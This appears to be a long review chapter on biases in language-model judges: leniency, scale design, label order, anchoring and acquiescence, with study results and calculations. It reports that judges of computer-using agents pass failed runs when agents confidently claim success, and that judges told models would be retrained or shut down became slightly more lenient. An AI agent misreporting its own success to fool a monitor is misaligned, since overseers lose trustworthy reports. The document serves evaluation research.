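A pass-or-fail verdict has no middle option, so an unsure judge must choose pass or fail. If it leans toward passing, the result is *false acceptance*, which means passing a response that is wrong or doesn't meet the criterion.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how often language model judges accept invalid feedback on programming homework. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high school students, and all 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

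A judge that rarely rejects feedback can look accurate because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, a judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid ones and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid ones would give about 907 correct verdicts. A judge that accepted everything would give 925.

A judge may pass faulty feedback because it is lenient or because it can't see the fault. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, has a measure that separates the two:

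$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of valid items the judge passes, and *F* is the share of invalid items it passes. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The result, *d′*, measures how well the judge distinguishes valid from invalid items, regardless of how strict it is.

For a judge that passes 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, *d′* is 1.75 − 0.67, or 1.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest of the 14 judges, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, for a *d′* of 1.07. By this measure, Gemini was stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. If the typical judge were strict enough to make both kinds of error equally often, it would get about 71% of each kind of item right. Its low catch rate therefore comes largely from leniency, although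 a *d′* near 1 is also poor. These calculations assume that a judge's impressions of valid and invalid items follow normal curves with the same spread.

Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

The newest models in that study came out in the first half of 2025. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges, including the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on a different task. They collected 1,019 records of AI agents using computers and phones, for example to edit a file or find something on a website. A judge read the agent's written thoughts and actions, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Three people had labeled every record,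 and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the records.

The table shows the share of successful and failed runs that six of the judges passed. The hard set contains 284 records, and the human labelers had disagreed on most of them.

| Judge | Successes passed, all records | Failures passed, all records | Successes passed, hard set | Failures passed, hard set |
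|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 13% | 63% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 13% | 48% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 20% | 91% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 91% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 54% | 99% | 98.5% |

Across all 27 judges, two-thirds of the errors were passes given to unfinished tasks. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. Part of this gap arose because there were more failures than successes to judge, but equal error rates would have produced a ratio of only 1.3 to one. The ratio was about two to one for the strongest judges. A few judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were too strict instead.

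On the hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally bad at telling success from failure. With successes and failures weighted equally, GPT-4o was right 54% of the time and Haiku 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. But GPT-4o passed nearly everything, while Haiku rejected most items. Most of the judges leaned toward passing when they couldn't tell success from failure.

Sun and colleagues traced much of the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changes to the screenshots affected only 5% to 7%. As a result, the judges tended to pass a failed run that ended with a confident claim of success. The leniency is therefore partly a content preference. A judge that relied on the screenshots over the agent's account might pass far fewer failures without changing its standards.

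A model's leniency can also differ between tasks. GPT-5.2, one of the strict judges of computer use, passed 30% of the faulty edits in *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), a test in which judges check changes to charts. Gemini 3 Pro passed 36%. An older study suggests that leniency grows when the criterion leaves more to interpretation. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025), GPT-4 gave pass-or-fail scores to science teachers' comments on classroom videos. It was more lenient than three trained people and a conventional scoring program. The gap was larger for comments on how a colleague responded to students, which is harder to define, than for comments on the students' ideas.

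The example verdicts in a prompt can also make a judge lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), judges decided whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. With balanced examples, their pass rate was close to the human rate, so they were not lenient to begin with. Skewed examples shifted them much more toward acceptance than toward rejection. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judges passed 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. When rejections outnumbered acceptances by the same margin, the pass rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate.

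### Do judges go easy when they know the consequences?

In the study of online workers, human supervisors who learned that their rating would determine the worker's pay gave ratings 9.7 points higher than other supervisors did for the same page result. The pay was $1 plus $2 multiplied by the rating and divided by 100, so the higher ratings added about 19 cents. When Rilke and Sliwka put the same information in GPT-5-mini's prompt, its ratings changed by −0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

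Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Context Over Content*. They had three judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, first with a neutral prompt and then with a statement about consequences. The judges were told either that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, all open models that were old by the time of the study.

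The reported effect is a drop of about 3 percentage points in unsafe verdicts. The largest shift was in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on subtly harmful responses to HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful content. It called 33.1% of these responses unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt said high scores would lead to wide release. The direction is surprising, because the prospect of millions of users ought to make a careful judge stricter. A keyword search of the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes before each verdict found no mention of the consequences.

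The detailed results are weaker than the headline. On subtly harmful HarmBench responses, all nine combinations of judge and consequence moved toward leniency, by 2.3 to 9.8 points. Results were mixed on subtly harmful responses to WildGuard, a second set of prompts, where Qwen2.5-72B became slightly stricter or didn't change. The averages reported for Qwen2.5-72B are supposed to cover both sets but match its HarmBench results alone. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including some in which nothing changed. DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge with randomness in its output. In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues found that rerunning a judge with a similar amount of randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, so the 9.8-point shift may be partly noise.

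The remaining disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. GPT-5-mini had a page result, a known average and an instruction that the rating should match the percentage of correct images. Together these almost completely determined its rating, so it had little room to be lenient. The safety judges had to decide whether a factual description of dangerous chemical reactions was harmful, which reasonable people could disagree about. Their verdicts on standard refusals, which are plainly safe, hardly changed.

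But the two studies also used different models and had different stakes. One threatened a human worker's small bonus, and the other threatened another model's continued existence. Rilke and Sliwka mentioned a bonus only in the experiment where GPT-5-mini already showed no leniency. A better test would add the bonus to the job applications, where the model was lenient and had more room for judgment. For now, the evidence that judges are more lenient when they know the consequences is limited to a few older models and to ambiguous cases.

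### When scores pile up in the middle, at the top, or nowhere

The middle is most crowded when its label describes ordinary work and the judge can't easily tell how far from ordinary something is. Ratings of chief executives, of the novelty of research ideas, and of typing results on the "Meets Expectations" scale are examples. For some subjects, a middle score can also be correct. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), between 44% and 67% of texts got a middle score for political leaning, depending on the scale, while 8% to 27% got one for sentiment. Many texts probably have no political leaning, but writers who express a feeling usually make clear whether it is good or bad.

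A judge can average near the midpoint without crowding the middle of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Thai bar exam essays an average score of 5.03, but nearly all its scores were either 3.5 or 7.5, as if it were grading pass or fail. Its written comments were coherent legal analysis, so the problem seems to have been how it used the scale.

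Scores cluster at the top of the scale when work looks finished and its faults take effort to find, as with job applications, feedback on code and the reports of computer-using agents. Sun and colleagues also asked their judges how well the actions in each successful run had served the instruction, and the judges gave almost every run the top rating. Single ratings of chatbot answers often cluster at the top too, which causes problems in training.

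However, judges aren't always lenient on tasks of this sort. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 combinations of model and prompt with the ratings of US workers who had experience in the relevant occupation. The workers had rated AI responses to tasks from their jobs on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. Of the 33 judges, 29 were more severe than the workers on average. Claude Opus 4.7's ratings averaged 3.23 points lower than the workers', and it considered 3.0% of the responses usable, against their 61.1%. Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly every response the same score and considered 97.9% usable. Even if the workers were generous, that wouldn't explain the gap between these two judges. The essay judges in Sunkavalli's audit were also mostly severe.

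Instructions to be strict don't reliably correct a lenient judge. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a short "strict grader" preamble improved seven models that had been giving too many marks on a machine learning exam, but it made ten others worse. On a computer vision exam, it raised the average error of most open models to at least 8 marks out of 35. A sentence in the preamble telling models never to give partial credit caused much of the damage.

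In the typing task, both kinds of crowding disappeared when GPT-5-mini was given each worker's result, the distribution of results, and labels that set the share of workers in each category. With the results but ordinary labels, more than half of the workers still got the middle rating, and with the 20% labels alone, the chief executives' ratings stayed high. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small and large judges gave nearly the same scores on exam questions when they had a marking scheme, and the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation. Without a marking scheme, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the scheme's benefit came from the official answer it contained.

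## How much do scale length, numbering and label wording change a score?

A developer who wants scores from a judge has to decide how many points the scale has, how to number them, and what the instructions say about each one. Survey researchers have studied the number of points for decades. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people rated a store or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and the ability to tell things apart, and results improved up to about seven points. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the number of response categories on the reliability and validity*, also recommend four to seven points and warn that extra options can add error when people can't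 tell them apart.

Rounding helps explain why the gains shrink. A rater whose opinion falls between two points has to pick one of them, which adds an error with a variance of about

$$\frac{h^2}{12}$$

where *h* is the distance between neighboring points. Suppose opinions range from 1 to 7. A four-point scale covers that range in steps of 2, so the rounding variance is 0.33. With seven points it is 0.08, and with 101 it is practically zero. Going from four points to seven therefore removes a variance of 0.25, while going from seven to 101 can remove only the remaining 0.08.

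### Scores out of 5, 10 and 100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six language models and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The items came from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chat answers. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

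The 0–5 scale performed best, but its lead over 0–100 is small. An ICC of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.02 with 150 items. The best scale also depended on the task, with agreement highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for chat answers, although each result comes from only 25 items.

The poor result for 0–10 may come partly from the human raters. The six men agreed with one another less on 0–10 than on 0–5 (0.836 against 0.904), while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The judges agreed with one another slightly more on 0–10 than on the other scales. But they also agreed with the women less on 0–10 than on 0–5 (0.805 against 0.831), so the men's scores don't fully explain the result.

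A larger difference appeared when Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's own scores across the three scales. Each judge scored all 5,497 items in the six benchmarks on every scale, and the researchers converted the scores to a common range. The average ICC between a judge's scores on the three scales was about 0.94 for sentence similarity and 0.95 for toxicity. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the average was 0.74, and Mistral-7B, the smallest judge, had an ICC of 0.48. Some of this inconsistency is probably random, because the judges ran at a setting that makes their output vary. The researchers did not repeat a run on the same scale, which would have helped show how much.

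*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks. It compared various number ranges with a five-point scale while keeping the scale's meaning the same. Normalized scores moved by more than 10 points for 19.9% of items on tasks that require judgment and 11.8% of items on tasks with checkable answers. One shifted range lowered the average score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, by 7.5 points. Some irregular ranges raised scores on other benchmarks, so no single correction would fit every case.

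### Ten judges on four scales

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Ten models rated the sentiment of 501 short texts and the toxicity of 521 others. They used four scales: whole numbers from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3 and from 0 to 100, and decimals from 0 to 1. The prompts had three levels of detail, from a one-line task description to a description of every point on the scale with many examples. This made 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt for each task. The researchers converted all scores to a range from 1 to 7 and compared them with the average rating of 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

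Most judges were close to the human raters on average. The bias, which is the judge's average score minus the human average, had a mean size of 0.11 points and was larger than 0.3 points in only 7% of the combinations. On toxicity, the judges did much better than two widely used conventional classifiers, which rated the texts 0.82 and 1.03 points too low.

The table shows, for each scale, the average size of the bias and the average error on a single text. The errors are larger because ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low when the bias is calculated.

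| Scale | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity | Error per text, sentiment | Error per text, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The −3 to 3 scale inflated toxicity ratings, probably because 0 looks like a neutral score. A completely harmless text should get −3 on this scale. If a judge gives it 0 to mean "not toxic", the converted score is 4 out of 7 instead of 1. A judge that made this mistake on one text in ten and rated the rest correctly would have a bias of about 0.3. The −3 to 3 scale caused no extra bias in sentiment ratings, where the midpoint is in fact neutral.

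People have a similar problem with negative numbers. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose a point from 0 to 5. When they ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose an equivalent point, from −5 to 0. Presumably people took −5 to mean failure, and 0 to mean only a lack of success. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* likewise cautions that negative scores may be hard to interpret for something like toxicity, which can't be less than absent.

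In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, changing only the scale moved a judge's toxicity bias by as much as 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the largest such change was 0.29 points and the average was 0.07. Most of the effect therefore came from one poorly chosen scale, and the most detailed prompts reduced it. Qwen 3.8 27B was an exception, since its toxicity bias averaged 0.23 with or without the −3 to 3 scale, the highest average of the ten models.

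The choice of scale can also change which judge looks best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0–100. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced the bias by about 35%, and most of that reduction came from mixing models rather than scales or prompts.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* found greater sensitivity across five models and three tasks. Changing a scale's format, range or sign moved scores by about 10% of the range on average and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category. Adding a rubric to the prompt didn't help, although detailed prompts did for toxicity in the other study. Detailed instructions may work mainly when they clear up a specific confusion, such as what 0 means on a scale from −3 to 3.

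### Why finer scales did better in one study

Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly better results from the 0–1 and 0–100 scales than from the seven-point ones, while Li, Zhao and colleagues got their best result from 0–5. The two findings are compatible because the studies varied different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues changed only the size of the numbers, since judges could give fractions, such as 3.5 out of 5, on every scale. On Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 1–7 scale, judges had to give whole numbers, but the target was a human average that could be a fraction, such as 4.6.

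Rounding can account for nearly all of the difference. For sentiment, the average error on the two finer scales was about 0.33 points. If errors are roughly normal, adding the rounding variance of a seven-point scale would raise this to 0.40, close to the 0.41 observed on the 1–7 scale. For toxicity, the same calculation raises 0.55 to 0.60, against an observed 0.61. So the finer scales probably did better because they offered more possible scores, and a scale from 0 to 5 with decimals might do just as well. Neither study compared whole numbers with fractions on the same range. The number of possible scores also matters when developers use the scores as training rewards, since a coarse scale produces more ties within a group of responses.

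### Detailed instructions for pass-or-fail verdicts

In their second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff removed the numerical scale and had the same ten models judge whether 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro were correct. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that covers many subjects, and the judges could see the official answers. The researchers again used three levels of prompt detail and ran each model with two amounts of reasoning.

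The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly changed with the prompt. But the share of their errors that were false acceptances, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call leniency, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest.

Leniency in this sense fell both because judges accepted fewer wrong answers and because they rejected more right ones. Each level of prompt detail produced 12,000 verdicts. With the shortest prompt, 406 were wrong, an estimated 330 false acceptances and 76 false rejections. With the longest prompt, 475 were wrong, an estimated 249 false acceptances and 226 false rejections. The detailed instructions therefore prevented about 80 false acceptances but caused about 150 false rejections.

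The longest prompt also changed what counted as correct. Judges given this prompt had to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and fail a response for a single critical error. A response that reached the right answer through a faulty step might therefore pass with the short prompt but fail with the long one. Most reference labels came from verdicts shared by at least 90% of the judge designs, so some of the "wrong" rejections may have applied the stricter standard correctly. The long prompt also had more worked examples, which alone can change how often judges accept responses.

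The choice of model mattered even more. False acceptances made up 41.1% of the errors for GPT-5.6 Terra and 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini was judging answers from another Google model, so a preference for familiar text may have contributed to its higher share. The amount of reasoning barely affected accuracy or the type of error. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

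### Reversing the numbers

A judge that understands a scale should be able to use it with the numbers reversed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by keeping the labels and swapping the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They then converted the reversed scores back to the normal scale:

$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s$$

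A score of *s* on a reversed 1-to-5 scale converts to 6 − *s*, so a 2 becomes a 4. If the judge follows the labels, the converted score should match the one it gives on the normal scale.

Some scores will differ anyway, because judges don't always repeat their own scores even at the least random setting. Each judge therefore scored everything twice on the normal scale and once on the reversed one. The agreement lost beyond this ordinary repeat noise is

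$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

*A*<sub>repeat</sub> is the share of items that got the same score in both normal runs. *A*<sub>reversed</sub> is the share that got the same score in the first normal run and in the reversed run after conversion.

One of the benchmarks was SummEval, which contains 1,600 news summaries. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, repeated 97.7% of its scores in the second normal run and matched 80.8% of them in the reversed run. Its loss was 0.977 − 0.808 = 0.169, so reversing the numbers changed about 17 more scores in every 100 than a rerun did. GPT-5.4 matched almost the same share in the reversed run, 81.9%, but repeated only 86.2% of its scores on the normal scale, so its loss was about 0.04. Without the repeat run, the two judges would have seemed about equally sensitive to the reversal.

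The study tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Agreement fell by more than repeat noise in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs and by the same amount in the other. In 30 pairs, the extra loss exceeded 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a practically important difference. The largest extra loss was 0.333, for Gemma on MT-Bench, but that benchmark used a ten-point scale, which makes exact matches harder. Larger models weren't necessarily better, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost more agreement than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

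On SummEval, six of the seven judges lost the least agreement when rating a summary's consistency with its source and the most when rating coherence or relevance. This may be because a judge can check consistency against the source text but has no such reference for coherence. That doesn't explain why safety, which had fairly explicit criteria, was one of the most affected categories on another benchmark.

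The measure treats a change from 5 to 4 the same as a change from 5 to 1, and it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. Reversed scales may also just be harder to use. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini repeat the reversed run on part of SummEval, it was somewhat less consistent than on the normal scale (86.6% against 90.2%). Allowing for this reduced its loss only from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points. The test shows that judges rely on the numbers as well as the labels, but it can't measure how much this distorts scores on an ordinary scale, where the two agree.

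Kim and colleagues propose scoring each response in both directions and averaging the results. Compared with a single normal run, this raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. On benchmarks with a known better answer, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases and lowered it in two. Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench, for example, rose from 82.8% to 85.9%.

However, averaging any two runs can reduce noise and break ties by allowing half points. It is fairer to compare the average of one normal and one reversed run with the average of two runs in the same direction, as Kim and colleagues did for four open judges on the five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both two normal runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two normal runs by 2.8 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, so most of the gain came from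 the reversed scale working better there. Averaging both directions avoids having to choose one, but there is little evidence that it cancels the bias.

### Rubric order, letters and Roman numerals

Changing the layout of a rubric can change the scores, even when each score keeps its meaning. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) started with a prompt that described the scores in order from 1 to 5. They then listed the descriptions from 5 to 1, shuffled them, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen-Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human ratings, for three of their five judges: the most stable, the least stable and a mid-sized one.

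| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions listed from 5 to 1 | 24% | 29% | 46% |
| Descriptions shuffled | 23% | 26% | 35% |
| Letter grades | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 29% | 33% |

There was no repeat run to measure ordinary noise, but in the scale-reversal study, GPT-4o-mini changed about 6% of its scores on the same benchmark when the prompt stayed the same. Noise therefore probably explains only a minority of the changes that followed prompt edits. Most of those changes were also small. Listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points, including scores that stayed the same.

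These changes had little effect on how well GPT-4o agreed with the human scores. Its rank correlation with them was 0.567 with the original prompt, 0.584 with the descending order, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, but the gains were small and differed between judges. Shuffling the descriptions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on all four benchmarks.

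Letter labels can also affect a score because letters have their own associations. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project reports that the same item got an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant highly sexist. Padolsey suggests that models associate high numbers with good things and so give low scores to bad ones. The letters could have caused a similar confusion, because A is usually a good grade and a judge might give it to a harmless text. Without a human score for the item, it isn't clear which average was more accurate.

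The order of the criteria also matters, but less. In Padolsey's tests, the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when judges rated it last. In one case, a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, and 4 when it also rated other criteria.

### Scores the judge has already seen

A judge's prompt may include a *reference answer*, which is an example response with the score it deserves. Li, Dou and colleagues tested reference answers with scores from 1 to 5. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give scores close to that score. References with a score of 5 didn't shift the judges' scores disproportionately toward 5, and they generally produced the best agreement with human scores.

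A reference answer scored 5 still changed 35% to 49% of the scores, more than most of the changes to order or symbols did. Many scores can therefore change while accuracy improves. It is also unclear how much of the pull came from the reference's number and how much from its quality, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the references scored 1 to 4 to match the description of each score. A reference scored 2 was therefore meant to be a weaker answer than one scored 4.

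If a judge sees an earlier score for the same response, that number could pull its new score toward it, which is called an *anchoring effect*. This can happen when a system sends a rejected answer back for revision and keeps the old score in the judge's prompt. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic experiment on anchoring in people, participants who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

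*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tests this situation with eight judges and 20 answers of decent quality. The judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. In one condition, they saw only the task, the answer and the rubric. In another, the prompt also described the answer as a revision and gave the number of attempts so far and the previous score. That score was a random number below 4, and the answer never changed.

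Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The average drop in score was much smaller for code reviews (0.05 points) than for factual answers (0.34).

The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. In a closer test with one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 had a 93% probability of giving a 5 when the prompt contained no earlier score. With an earlier score in the prompt, its new score averaged 4.36 and almost always began with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points. The summary result looks like anchoring. The creative writing result could mean that the judge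 treated the earlier rejection as evidence of a fault, which would be reasonable if the old score had been real. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every earlier score was below the pass mark and no prompt included an irrelevant number.

Simple instructions didn't solve the problem. On that same summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 when the prompt told it to disregard earlier scores, and by 0.63 when it had to analyze each criterion first. Telling it to disregard earlier scores did stop the size of the earlier score from affecting the new one.

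The warning worked better on a set of 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. Without the warning, a wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% on messages that an older classifier had labeled correctly. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. On messages the classifier had labeled incorrectly, GPT-4.1 with the ordinary prompt corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. Adding the warning raised the second figure to 22.5%, but GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% with the warning and no old label. If a system doesn't need the earlier label, leaving it out of the prompt is safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

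## Do language models share these habits with people, and what causes them?

A language model and a tired supervisor may both give mostly 3s, but for different reasons. The reasons matter because survey researchers designed their remedies for people. Shortening a questionnaire, for example, works by reducing boredom, so it won't help with a rater that doesn't get bored.

### Survey questions that sway people

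Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took questions from a US opinion panel and altered them in five ways known to sway people. One alteration turns a choice between whether the country is "more united" or "more divided" into a leading question, asking "wouldn't you agree" that it is more united. The others switch between allowing and forbidding, reverse the order of the options, add a "don't know" option, or remove the middle of the scale. As a control, the researchers added typos and scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. They put the resulting 2,578 pairs of questions to nine versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 and collected 50 answers to each question.

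None of the nine models shifted the way people do on all five alterations, and all nine shifted significantly in response to some of the typos or scrambled letters. Even the most human-like model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, shifted significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters on three of the five sets of questions. People who are sure of their opinion are harder to sway, but seven of the models showed no such relationship.

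These models are now several generations old, and the study compared them with published findings about people rather than with people answering the same questions. Its control is still useful because, if a model's answers change as much after a typo as after a leading question, we can infer little from the second change about whether the model is suggestible.

### Leaning toward yes or no

By one estimate, acquiescence affects roughly 10% of human answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for it in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, using classification questions about legal texts. One neutral question, for instance, was whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions were whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed.

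On the 3,394 English questions, the models answered "no" to the plain yes-or-no version 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral version. Braun concludes that the models lean toward "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The counts for the "disagree" version don't support that conclusion. A "no" there means that the clause is valid, but the analysis compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral version. The correct comparison is with the number of "valid" answers, and all five models answered "no" less often than that.

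A simpler check is to count the yes answers across the "agree" and "disagree" versions. A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of the two, so half of its answers should be yes. By the published counts, the share was 60% to 65% for four of the models and 49% for GPT-4o. The higher shares look more like human acquiescence than its opposite, although some of the excess may come from trouble with the awkward "disagree" question.

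The answer format also affects how often models agree. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents and react to 210 statements about values. The models supported 74.5% of the statements on a scale from 0 to 10, where anything above 5 counted as support, but only 60.7% when they answered yes or no. People in a Honduran survey, by contrast, expressed support more often in the yes-or-no format. The models' 0-to-10 figure may be inflated because a lukewarm 6 counts as support.

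A second experiment used news headlines that people had already rated. The models judged 39.9% of them positive on a six-point scale, but only 24.6% when they had to choose between two arbitrary letters, so the word "no" can't fully explain the drop. The word also had an effect, since the models answered "no" about 68% of the time across the questions "is this headline positive?" and "is this headline negative?". Some of those answers may be correct, because a neutral headline is neither positive nor negative.

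Later work suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models simple questions, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Most favored one answer, yes or no, regardless of the logic. A model that always answers yes gets half of a balanced test right, so Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on yes-items or no-items, whichever was lower. Only nine models beat chance. Rewording a negation, for example from "incorrect" to "not correct", changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

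A bias toward "yes" in these tests could reflect the moral verdict, the word itself or its position, since "yes" usually comes first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the three separately in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or its position, not from the moral verdict.

### Answering a survey and grading work

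A model that answers a survey usually has no true answer to report. It has no neighbors whose politics it could describe, for example, and in the study by Lu and colleagues it was answering as the respondents it played. When a model judges a response, however, the response has some quality whether or not the model can detect it, so researchers can measure a lean toward yes by counting false acceptances.

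A model's bias when answering questions may not carry over to judging. GPT-4o said yes to about half of Braun's paired questions, but when it judged difficult runs by computer-using agents, it passed most of the failed ones. Judges also differ on the same work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that, on answers where nearly all judge designs agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all false rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false acceptances. So it isn't safe to assume that an untested judge leans toward accepting or toward rejecting.

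### Appraisals in the training text

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models avoid low ratings because people do. Appraisals and public writing about business leaders are mostly positive and seldom harsh, and a model trained on such text may learn that a 3 or a 4 usually follows a request for a rating.

The idea is plausible, but it was offered after the fact and without a test. A direct test would train similar models on text with and without the mild appraisals, then compare their ratings. The idea would also have to explain why many models give lower scores than both essay graders and experienced workers, since neither group is known for being harsher in writing than in its scores.

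### Training a model to give answers people like

After learning from text, most models go through *alignment training*, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. People may prefer encouraging answers, so this stage could also teach leniency.

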